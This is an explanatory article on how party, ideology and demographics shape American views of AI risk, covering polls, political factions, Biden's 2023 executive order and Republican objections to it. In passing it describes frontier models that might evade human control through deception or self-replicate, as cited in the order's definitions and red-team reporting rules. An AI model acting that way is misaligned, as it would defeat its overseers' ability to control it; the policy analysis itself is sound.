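# How Views on AI Risk Divide by Party and Ideology

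## What does it mean for AI risk to be a partisan issue, and who are the camps?

AI risk is any serious harm that artificial intelligence might cause, from lost jobs to machines that escape human control. Few people outside the field gave it much thought until OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Since then, politicians and voters have argued over how serious the dangers are and what government should do about them. An issue is partisan to the extent that people's party predicts their view of it. Abortion in the United States is strongly partisan. AI is less so, or at least less settled. *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, an August 2026 essay in The American Conservative, called it a rare important issue on which politicians and voters are "still making up their minds".

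For the next two years, a federal AI law will need either President Donald Trump's signature or the votes of many Republicans in Congress to override his veto. Democrats won both houses on November 3, 2026, but Trump, a Republican, remains in office and has vowed to veto their bills, according to MPR News' *Democrats win the U.S. House and take unified control of Congress* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, and Democrats will hold at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats, by the count in Mesa's *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (2026).

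### Five kinds of harm

The plainest of the harms is job loss, which happens when AI does work that people are now paid to do. A translator may be sure that AI will end her trade and still regard talk of machines seizing power as science fiction. Discrimination means that an AI system treats some groups worse than others, for example in hiring or policing. Researchers who study discrimination tend to put the chance of uncontrollable AI in the foreseeable future near zero, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024).

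Misuse is harm that someone does on purpose with AI's help, such as a cyberattack or the design of a pathogen. A biosecurity officer may fear misuse because he expects AI models to do what any user asks, and so worry little about loss of control. Concentrated power means that AI gives a few companies or officials control over everyone else. Someone with this fear may like the technology, expect it to create more jobs than it destroys, and object only to who owns it. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people who build or run it. Bristow and colleagues note that some people who fear this have dismissed discrimination as a collection of "pet issues".

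Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass casualties or comparable damage, either because people misuse it or because it acts against human intent. Human extinction is the extreme case. Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Alignment is work on making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend.

A 2023 dispute between two groups, neither of them a political party, brought the difference between these fears into the open. That March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, published a letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their largest models for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. Some of the sharpest criticism came from other researchers who work on the dangers of AI, who thought the letter drew attention to speculation and away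 from harms the industry was already causing. Bristow and colleagues retell the episode partly to warn that the picture of two hostile camps is a caricature. They argue that both groups distrust the companies to take responsibility seriously and support many of the same rules.

### Polarization, sorting, cues and ownership

Polarization means the two parties' views move further apart. Partisan sorting means people who share a view gather in one party, whether or not anyone's view becomes more extreme.

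Suppose a country has 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans, and each rates their worry about AI from 0 to 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone answers 8 (worried), 5 (unsure) or 2 (relaxed).

| | Worried (8) | Unsure (5) | Relaxed (2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, before | 40 | 20 | 40 | 5.0 |
| Republicans, before | 40 | 20 | 40 | 5.0 |
| Democrats, after | 70 | 20 | 10 | 6.8 |
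| Republicans, after | 10 | 20 | 70 | 3.2 |

Between the two surveys, 30 worried Republicans became Democrats and 30 relaxed Democrats became Republicans, but nobody changed their mind about AI. The country still has 80 worried people, 40 unsure and 80 relaxed, and its average is still 5.0. The gap between the parties' averages has grown from zero to 3.6 points, even though the public as a whole is no more divided over AI than before.

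If, starting from the original numbers, the unsure members instead make up their minds, half each way, each party has 50 worried members and 50 relaxed ones. No one is left in the middle, but both parties still average 5.0, so there is no gap between them.

The political scientist Morris Fiorina uses similar examples in *The Political Parties Have Sorted*. He reserves "polarization" for the vanishing middle, a narrower meaning than the definition above. In a companion essay from the 2016 campaign season, the Hoover Institution's *Has the American Public Polarized?*, he found no such polarization among Americans at large, but a great deal of sorting. His colleague Alan Abramowitz had already rejected the distinction in The American Interest's *America's Polarized Public* (2013), where he called sorting and polarization "two sides of the same phenomenon". Their dispute is partly about words,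 because both agree that the parties have moved apart. They disagree about how far the change extends beyond activists and politicians, a question that anyone reading a poll on AI also has to ask.

The "after" rows of the table could also come about without anyone changing party. If Democratic leaders called AI an emergency and Republican leaders called the fear hysterical, 30 relaxed Democrats and 30 worried Republicans might change their answers to match. Such a signal from a party's leaders to its supporters is called an elite cue. To find out whether people had changed their party or their answers, a researcher would have to question the same people twice, because polls of two different samples could look the same either way. In the research that Fiorina reviews, the political class usually sorts first and the attentive public follows. Delegates to the parties' conventions had begun to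 diverge on abortion before the Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* ruling of 1973, and ordinary Democrats and Republicans took nearly two decades longer. If AI takes a similar course, a split among politicians today may be a good guide to how voters will divide later, though it shows little about how they divide now.

Issue ownership is a party's reputation with voters as the one that handles an issue best. Americans trust Democrats more on health care, education, the environment and the safety net, and Republicans more on immigration, crime, defense and low taxes, according to Warner's *Governing Party Issue Ownership and How Citizens Assess Conditions*. AI is on neither list, but it overlaps with issues on both. A campaign about workers losing their jobs to AI tends to bring up the safety net, which gives Democrats an initial advantage, while one about Chinese military AI tends to bring up defense,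 which gives Republicans one.

### Worry, policy and trust

AI risk can be a partisan issue in several ways. Party can shape how worried people are, which policy they want, and whom they trust to carry it out, but it need not shape all three. A Democrat and a Republican may be equally afraid that a model will help a terrorist build a biological weapon, yet the Democrat may want the government to license frontier models while the Republican would rather let victims sue the developers. Or they may both want licenses but disagree about whether Trump's appointees can be trusted to issue them.

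There is some evidence that the parties differ more on AI policy than on worry about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) used surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and 2023. Republicans were consistently less supportive than Democrats of government regulation and of specific policies on unemployment, safety and fairness. The two parties' officials differed less on how AI would affect society. The gap on regulation also showed signs of narrowing, with a majority of Republicans in favor by the second survey. The respondents were officials rather than ordinary voters, and they answered before AI became a subject of national campaigns, so the result shows that this pattern is possible, but not that it still holds.

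People's worry about AI and their views on policy may also influence each other. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) ran four studies testing the idea that people who dislike a remedy start to doubt the problem. They traced part of Republicans' skepticism about environmental science to a conflict between Republican values and the remedies usually proposed. Liberals who supported gun control showed a similar bias about crime. None of the studies concerned AI, but by analogy, if the only remedy conservatives hear about is a new federal agency, some of them may decide that AI risk is not so serious.

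### The camps

Party labels hide most of the disagreement about AI. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two opposing sides. Seven loose camps recur in the American debate, and many people partly belong to two.

The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials, mostly from Silicon Valley, who back Republicans and want fast, lightly regulated AI development. They include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, formerly Trump's "AI czar". The camp brings Republicans few votes, so it has mostly asked for favors on issues that voters ignore. But Leicht points out in *the devil you know* that AI is quickly becoming an issue voters pay attention to.

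The populist right distrusts large technology companies and puts workers, families and national identity first. This camp includes Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, who warns of "technofeudalism".

Libertarians want a small state and judge an AI law by how much power it gives officials, which usually puts them on the same side as the tech right. But *The AI Factions*, a September 2026 guide by Gage, reports that in 2025 the libertarian-leaning senator Rand Paul joined Hawley, Bannon and the left-wing senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren in opposing the state-law moratorium, a proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws for several years.

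National-security hawks, who are in both parties, judge AI policy mainly by its effect on rivalry with China. They often agree with the tech right that America must build AI quickly. But many oppose selling advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, unlike Sacks and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

Progressives, meaning the left wing of the Democratic coalition and many unions and civil-rights groups, emphasize discrimination, jobs and corporate power. They treat AI more as the latest thing that very rich companies own than as a strange new technology.

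The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, funders and campaigners whose main concern is catastrophic AI risk. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen traces it to the Extropians, a techno-optimist mailing list of the mid-1990s where a teenager named Eliezer Yudkowsky became a prominent voice. The movement is not tied to a political party, and it is divided between people who want to shut down frontier development and people who work with or for a developer such as Anthropic.

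Moderates in both parties want growth and some safeguards, and most have not made AI a cause. Their outlook goes back at least to the first phase of internet policy, when, according to Mehlman and Perault (2024), "new Democrats" and "free market conservatives" both saw technology as a force for good.

### Two published maps

Other sources divide the camps differently. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), the November edition of the same guide, lists six factions across the whole political spectrum. Its publisher, the Higher Ground Institute, is a progressive group that aims to help "progressive organizations harness emerging technologies". The American Conservative, a magazine co-founded by the populist politician Pat Buchanan, divides only the right, into three factions.

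| Camp | Gage | The American Conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Tech right | Tech Right | Techno-optimists |
| Populist right | MAGA Populists | Skeptics |
| Libertarians | No faction | No camp |
| National-security hawks | No faction | No camp; a dispute over chip exports cuts across the three |
| Progressives | AI Ethics and AI Populists | Outside its subject |
| AI safety movement | AI Safety | Outside its subject |
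| Moderates | Pragmatists, roughly | A pro-business middle (Republicans only) |

The largest difference is in the bottom row. The American Conservative's pro-business middle includes the overwhelming majority of elected Republicans, who lean weakly toward the techno-optimists and could still change their position. Gage's Pragmatists are a much smaller group, the people who shape the text of bills. Her guide follows organizations and money, where uncommitted legislators rarely show up, so the magazine is more useful for judging how a Republican Senate caucus might vote. Only Gage helps with the left, which she usefully splits into AI Ethics, which concentrates on bias and discrimination, and AI Populists, who ask who holds power over the technology.

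The two maps classify one organization differently. Gage lists the Alliance for a Better Future as a pro-AI ally of the tech right's campaign network. The American Conservative presents it as a socially conservative policy group, one of whose advisers compares unconstrained AI development to a runaway train. Perhaps a group can want protections for children and also spend money on Republicans whom the industry likes. Still, looking at what a group supports is more informative than relying on either map's label.

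The camps add to the confusion by using the word "safety" differently. According to Gage, the AI safety movement uses it to mean preventing extinction, the AI Ethics faction to mean preventing bias, and MAGA Populists to mean protecting children. The tech right takes it to mean a scheme by big companies to write rules that shut out their rivals.

### Dates

- October 30, 2023: President Joe Biden signs an executive order on AI safety.
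- September 29, 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk from frontier models.
- November 5, 2024: Donald Trump wins the presidential election.
- January 20, 2025: Trump revokes Biden's order.
- July 1, 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip the state-law moratorium from a budget bill.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a law on transparency for frontier developers.
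- December 11, 2025: Trump signs an executive order that creates a task force to sue states over their AI laws.
- November 3, 2026: Democrats win the House and the Senate.

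## Do party and ideology predict what the public thinks about AI risk?

Party only weakly predicts how worried Americans are about AI, but it strongly predicts whether they think President Trump is handling it well. It moderately predicts their views on regulation. Worry may be starting to divide by party too. For years the parties differed little, or Republicans were more worried, but in polls from September 2026 Democrats were much more alarmed.

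### Worry

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. At first, more Republicans than Democrats said they were more concerned than excited, by 59% to 46% in 2023. Anderson and Bishop (2025) report in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* that the gap had closed by June 2025, when 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats gave that answer in a survey of 5,023 adults. The Democratic share had risen from 31% in 2021. Among all adults, the share was 52% in June 2026, little changed from 50% a year earlier (Pew Research Center, 2026).

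People may be concerned about AI in daily life, because of fake videos or phones that invade their privacy, without thinking about catastrophe. In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues report a national poll from April 2025 that asked about catastrophic risk. They found that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity.

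That gap may have grown since. In 2023, similar shares of conservatives (45%) and liberals (42%) feared that AI would wipe out humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives (44%), according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. In the same month, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Those figures may exaggerate the difference in worry, because the 29% excludes Republicans who consider the risks real but moderate.

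Views on the speed of AI development may also have changed during 2026. In May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans told YouGov (2026) that it was too fast. In late September, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults a similar question. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it was too fast. The Republican share was 14 points lower than in May, while the Democratic share was nearly unchanged.

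Some Republicans may have taken their cue from Trump, which could explain the drop. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that leaders of the companies developing frontier models had begun calling for a slowdown, and that Trump had pushed back, citing China. But the two polls came from different organizations with different samples, and the May poll also found fewer people who thought AI was moving too slowly (2%, compared with 8% in the other poll). Some of the 14-point drop could therefore reflect differences between the pollsters.

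Concern about catastrophic AI risk is still not confined to one party. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. A majority that large must include many people from each party. More adults worried about misuse than loss of control, with 52% more worried about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so.

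The size of the party gap also depends on the type of harm. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys. In the second, conducted in June and July 2026, 1,320 adults said how they expected AI to affect various parts of life over ten years. On the environment, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected a negative effect, and on jobs 66% and 50% did. The gap was only 9 points on privacy (74% and 65%) and on children's safety online (66% and 57%). In the earlier survey, 57% of each party expected a positive effect on medical research. The widest gap was on the environment, an issue on which voters already trust Democrats more, so some of these answers may reflect existing party loyalties as much as views of AI.

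### Policy

Most Republicans want more regulation of AI, though the majority is smaller than among Democrats. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate it. 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans answered "too little". Another 31% of Republicans answered "about the right amount", and 9% answered "too much". Few Republican voters therefore share the tech right's complaint about heavy-handed regulation, at least when asked in these terms.

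Stricter wording produces a similar result. In April 2025, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told Eichen and colleagues that the government should strictly regulate AI. Party no longer had a significant effect once the researchers controlled for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age. The parties still differ, but most liberals are Democrats and most conservatives are Republicans, so controlling for ideology also removes much of the difference between the parties.

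When Quinnipiac asked whether AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% said yes. Mentioning the drawback makes this result more informative, because respondents can easily agree to a rule when no drawback is mentioned.

The parties also share several priorities. According to Labow, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, protect American workers and promote innovation. They differed more on environmental harm and competition with other countries. But voters who want both human control and innovation have not yet had to choose between them, and this agreement may not last if a bill trades one goal for another.

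### Trust

Views about who should be in charge of AI have changed most. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, Democrats had become the more doubtful party, at 74% to Republicans' 61%, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). A gap had also opened over whether US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. About 60% of each party were doubtful in 2024, compared with 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats two years later.

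Democrats trust the European Union more than the United States to regulate AI. In a March 2025 Pew survey of 3,605 adults, which asked about several governments, 54% of Democrats trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively and 36% trusted the US. Anderson and Bishop report that among Republicans, a third trusted the EU and 54% trusted the US. Most people know little about how the EU regulates AI, so respondents were probably judging the governments more than their AI rules.

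Many Democrats distrust the government to regulate AI but still want it to do more. In one survey, 74% doubted its ability to regulate AI, and in another, 80% thought it had regulated too little. If the two surveys describe the same population, at least 54% of Democrats hold both views. They may want rules that this administration would not write, or tougher rules because they expect weak enforcement.

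Companies have also acquired partisan reputations, some of them quickly. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, which rates the most visible brands in America, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024. By 2026 the gap was 12 points, Axios reported. Anthropic's gap in 2026 was only 1 point. The small gap is surprising because Anthropic had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Many Republicans may not have heard of the dispute, or may not have minded it.

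Neither party has a consistent lead on AI in the polls yet. In an April 2026 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 51% said Democrats would handle AI better and 46% said Republicans, a difference within the margin of error (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). Republicans had a small edge in a New York Times/Siena poll in September (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*). A week later, Democrats had a significant advantage in a Rasmussen Reports poll (*Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*). AP-NORC let respondents say that they trusted neither party, and 39% did, while 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans. The leads in the other polls may partly come from people picking a side because a pollster asked them to.

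### Why the polls seem to conflict

The wording of a question can greatly change the partisan gap on AI regulation. The Annenberg center surveyed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20, 2026, and found that 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap of 24 points. The center also asked whether Kamala Harris, Trump's Democratic opponent in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump on each of eight issues. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have done better, a gap of 65 points.

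The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) presents this as a sign that AI is less polarized than other issues, because the 65-point gap between the parties was the smallest of the eight. The gap was 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. On AI, 22% of each party thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump, compared with 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans on immigration. The comparison is fair, but 65 points is still a very large gap, and a loyal Republican can answer a question comparing Harris with Trump without having thought about AI.

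The table orders eight results by the size of the gap.

| What people said | Source | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Anderson and Bishop | June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI's effect on the US will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | 41% | 36% | 5 |
| AI will threaten humanity's future | Eichen and colleagues | April 2025 | 60% | 53% | 7 |
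| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow | September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov | September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Harris would have done better than Trump on AI regulation | Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | 73% | 8% | 65 |

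Up to the summer of 2026, the parties differed little on questions about AI's dangers and more on questions about government. The two September results break that pattern. The parties may have begun to differ in how much they worry about AI, but two questions from a single month, weeks before an election, are weak evidence.

### Do people warm to AI when their party holds power?

The sociologist Jason Jones proposes that partisans' support for a powerful new technology may depend on how much power their party has in the federal government. His paper *Support for AI Development* (2026) provides unusually detailed data for testing this idea. Every day since April 18, 2024, an automated system has recruited 11 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. They rate their agreement with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence" on a seven-point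 scale, which Jones scores from -3 to +3. By May 31, 2026, 8,551 people had taken part.

Average support was 0.99 over the first 30 days of the series and 0.46 over the last 30, so Americans in the sample still favored AI development, but less than before. Jones estimates that support rose until about April 2025 and then fell by almost a full point a year. Average Republican support overtook Democratic support in December 2024, the month after Trump won the election, and stayed higher.

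Several polls fit the hypothesis. Republicans were the more worried party in Pew's surveys under Biden, and their concern had fallen by the time Trump was back in office. Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI also reversed, although we would expect people's trust in a government to depend partly on who runs it. In the 2026 Axios Harris poll, 44% of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35% of Democrats.

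Other results fit the hypothesis less well. Democratic concern rose by 15 points between 2021 and 2023, while a Democrat was president. The hypothesis can still hold if power affects only the gap between the parties, and something else, such as the arrival of ChatGPT, worried everyone at once. The data center results are harder to reconcile with it. Between the two Annenberg surveys, the share of Republicans who opposed building new data centers in their area rose from 39% to 54%, under a Republican president who opposed slowing AI down. Democratic opposition also rose, from 57% to 69%. The center interviewed 1,241 of the same people both times and found about the same overall change among them, so many individuals had changed their minds.

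A narrower explanation is that Republicans have warmed to companies that get on well with Trump. That would explain the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic better than a general warmth toward AI, which should have helped both. But two companies are a small sample, and they differ in many ways besides their relations with the president.

Jones acknowledges that his survey series cannot show which of these explanations is right. It covers only one change of president, and much else changed around the same time. Jones suggests that Republicans may have come to like AI more as it became more commercial, or that Democrats may have come to like it less as they began to associate it with Elon Musk. A second transfer of power would help separate the causes. A partial one is coming, because Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, after all of these polls. Jones plans to continue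 the survey until at least June 2027. If the hypothesis is right, the gap should shrink, though perhaps only a little while Trump remains president.

The data also have limits. Because different people answer each day, the series cannot show whether Republicans came to like AI or people who liked AI became Republicans. Eleven people a day is about 330 a month before dividing them by party, so the exact month of the crossing is uncertain. Only about 5% of respondents are 65 or older. The question measures support for developing AI, and a person can consider AI dangerous and still want the United States to build it.

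### Ideology and economic beliefs

Left-right ideology made little difference to support for AI regulation in a much larger study. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg then used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic goes with a higher or lower answer among otherwise similar people.

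| Comparison | Difference in support for regulation (points on the 7-point scale) |
|---|---|
| High rather than low education | +0.66 |
| Sees AI as a risk rather than an opportunity | +0.63 |
| High rather than low income | +0.62 |
| Aged 65 or over rather than 18–34 | +0.60 |
| High rather than low knowledge of AI | +0.26 |
| High rather than low trust in technology firms | +0.13 (may be chance) |
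| High rather than low trust in government | +0.12 (may be chance) |
| Left rather than center | +0.09 (may be chance) |
| Right rather than center | -0.04 (may be chance) |
| Woman rather than man | +0.01 (may be chance) |

A difference of 0.63 is what would appear if 63 out of 100 people who see AI mainly as a risk each answered one step higher, say 6 instead of 5, than a similar person who sees it mainly as an opportunity, and the other 37 gave the same answer. For people on the left compared with similar people on the right, the number answering one step higher would be 13.

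Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that people's views on regulating AI depend mainly on how risky they think it is, but in their own figures education, income and age matter about as much. It is also unclear whether perceived risk shapes views on regulation or the other way around. Someone who already dislikes technology companies and wants to restrain them may describe AI as risky for that reason, which is the reverse of the solution aversion that Campbell and Kay found.

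The study measured ideology with three questions, about income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government. The answers reveal little about a religious conservative's objections to AI. The results also combine seven countries, and being on the left means something different in China than in the United States. Averaging across countries could hide a real difference among the 2,012 Americans.

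In an experiment in the same study, respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for AI in the workplace, policing or war. The proposals varied at random in their aim (safety or innovation), source (governments or technology firms) and scope (national or international). People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted that people on the left would have a stronger preference for government over company rules, but they found no such effect.

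In Germany, political preference predicted views on AI regulation but not fear of uncontrollable AI. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analyzed June 2023 telephone interviews with 1,506 people using a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers help to predict which others. The party family that respondents meant to vote for (left, right or other) accounted for 13.4% of the variation in whether they wanted legal requirements for AI, but 0.0% of the variation in whether they feared that AI would become uncontrollable. Whether they thought AI would make everyday life easier accounted for 41.0% of the variation in that fear.

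The 13.4% is less impressive than it sounds, because nine in ten Germans wanted legal requirements and there was little variation to explain. In the model, support was 94% among left-wing voters and 88% among right-wing ones. The researchers also set up the network so that politics could influence attitudes to AI but not the other way round, so its arrows are not evidence about causes. Still, the result is consistent with the survey of local American officials, who differed by party more on regulation than on AI's likely effects.

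Beliefs about AI's economic effects seem to divide people along more familiar political lines. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, describes a study in *Public Opinion Quarterly* by Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues. They asked about 6,000 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect prices, product quality and jobs, and whether it would help workers or replace them. They identified four types of belief, ranging from strong support to a sense of threat. People who felt threatened favored policies to delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred to help workers adapt through retraining and other support. These types correlated with existing political preferences, although Dolan does not report how closely.

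This is compatible with the seven-country study. People on the left and right may agree that AI needs regulation but disagree about whether the government should protect existing jobs. People argued about layoffs and retraining long before AI, and voters can apply their old positions to AI.

### Temperament, sex, age and religion

Willingness to take risks was a strong predictor in Jones's data. People rated themselves from 0, not at all willing, to 10, very willing, and each extra point was associated with about 0.2 more support for AI development. A difference of a little over three points therefore corresponds to the same gap in support as that between men, who averaged 1.34, and women, who averaged 0.67. Trust in other people was a weaker predictor. Support averaged 1.11 among those who thought most people can be trusted and 0.89 among those who thought you can't be too careful, so both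 groups were in favor on balance.

Women view AI less favorably than men do, but in the seven-country study men and women gave almost identical answers about whether AI needs regulation. Although the two studies asked different questions of different populations, together they suggest that enthusiasm for AI and opposition to regulating it are separate attitudes.

Age can matter more than party. In the June and July Annenberg survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. That 17-point gap is more than three times the gap between the parties. Jones also found that support was falling faster among younger people. Since young voters lean Democratic, some of what looks like a party difference may be an age difference. But in the May YouGov poll, young people were more likely than older people to believe that AI's economic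 gains would benefit everyone, though they were also more likely to fear for jobs they depend on.

The gap between users and non-users was larger still. Of people who had not used AI in the past month, 54% expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Using AI may reassure people, or people who dislike it may avoid it. Still, 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate AI.

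There is much less evidence on religion. In the April Fox News poll, 52% of Catholics and 54% of voters in households earning $100,000 or more viewed AI favorably, compared with 43% of all voters. The poll did not compare Catholics with other voters of the same party, income and age, so it cannot show that religion caused the difference.

### Can party leaders change people's minds?

Opinions about AI are probably held loosely enough for leaders to influence. When the Annenberg center asked the same people the same question about AI's effect on the country twice, four months apart, the correlation between their answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Some of the difference is ordinary survey noise, but some people evidently had no settled view.

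To test whether party cues change people's views on AI, a researcher could describe the same AI proposal to randomly assigned groups, telling one that Trump supports it, another that Democratic leaders do, and a third nothing about who supports it. Any difference between the groups' answers beyond chance would be an effect of the cue. No one seems to have run this experiment for AI yet.

The economist Siyu Wang has registered a related experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization* (Wang 2026). Wang planned to randomly assign 600 to 800 people to think about an economic group they belong to, a cultural group they belong to, or neither. Participants would then divide $100 among four organizations that deal with different consequences of AI and give their views on policies about inequality, job retraining, national security and discrimination. The registration, last updated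 in September 2026, contains no results. With 600 people, the study could reliably detect a difference in how people who identify with economic groups and those who identify with cultural groups respond only if it were about half a standard deviation, which is large for this kind of exercise. The study could show whether people judge AI differently when they think of themselves as workers rather than as Christians, for example, but it does not test how party leaders influence those judgments.

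## How did the Biden administration treat AI risk, and is AI safety a Democratic cause?

The parties' first big fight over AI was about an executive order (an instruction to federal agencies) that President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order treated AI as both a threat to civil rights and a possible cause of catastrophe, and Republicans promised to repeal it. Some of them also argued that the AI safety movement is a Democratic project. They have good evidence about the movement's money, but their case is weaker on who supports its policies. Whether frontier models are dangerous does not depend on the movement's party ties.

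### Civil rights and catastrophe in one policy

The Biden White House first approached AI risk as a civil rights issue. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, it published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of five protections without legal force. The blueprint called for AI systems that are safe and effective, don't discriminate, and respect people's privacy. It also called for people to be told when a system is making decisions about them and to be able to turn to a human instead.

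In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test new frontier models before release, internally and with outsiders, and share information about risks. Eight more companies joined in September. The promises were voluntary and covered bias and privacy as well as security.

The executive order combined both concerns. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) sets out eight principles. One commits the administration to "equity and civil rights" and cites the Blueprint and an earlier order on racial equity. Others concern collective bargaining, and fraud and bias in fields such as housing and healthcare. But the order also defines a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a frontier model that could do serious harm, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build biological or nuclear weapons, by finding and exploiting software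 flaws automatically, or by evading human control through deception.

Soon afterwards the Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute, a small body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to work out how to test these models.

The order addressed some concerns of both groups of researchers who had quarreled over the pause letter earlier that year. It also gave politicians who disliked its passages on equity a reason to oppose the whole document, including the parts about weapons.

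### How the reporting rule worked

Most of the order consisted of instructions to agencies. Its main requirement for private companies was in section 4.2, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the federal government broad powers over industry. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing a dual-use foundation model or showed that it intended to.

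A company had to describe its training plans and how it protected them from attack. It had to disclose who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs) and how it kept them secure. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous. Until NIST wrote guidance for these tests, the company had to include the results of any tests it had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

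The Commerce Department was supposed to define which models the rule covered. Until it did, the rule applied to any model that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second, if its machines shared a site and fast connections. At that speed, a cluster would reach the main threshold in about eleven and a half days, though real training runs would take longer because they fall short of the theoretical maximum.

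Section 4.2 did not require companies to get permission, so a developer that reported an alarming test result could still release the model unless another law prevented it. The rule also left out nearly all start-ups because few could pay for training on that scale, though the Commerce Department could have lowered the threshold later.

### What Republicans objected to

The early attacks were mostly about the Defense Production Act. At a hearing in December 2023, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called Biden's use of the law inconsistent because he had invoked it against AI developers but not to speed up environmental permits for chip production, Axios (2023) reported. In Politico's *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024), Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota said, "There's not a national emergency."

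Representative Nancy Mace developed the argument in her opening remarks at a March 2024 hearing, published in the House Oversight Committee's *Mace Opens Second Hearing on White House Overreach on AI* (2024). She said that the country was not at war and that if AI was an emergency, it was not a temporary one, so the president's new powers had no natural end. She cited a letter in which the attorneys general of twenty states argued that the act lets the government promote production, not "gatekeep and regulate emerging technologies". She also feared that forcing developers to share sensitive data would scare some of them off and help China. But she welcomed the parts of the order that strengthened the government's own AI workforce. A person who takes catastrophic AI risk seriously could accept most of her argument and ask Congress to pass a proper law instead.

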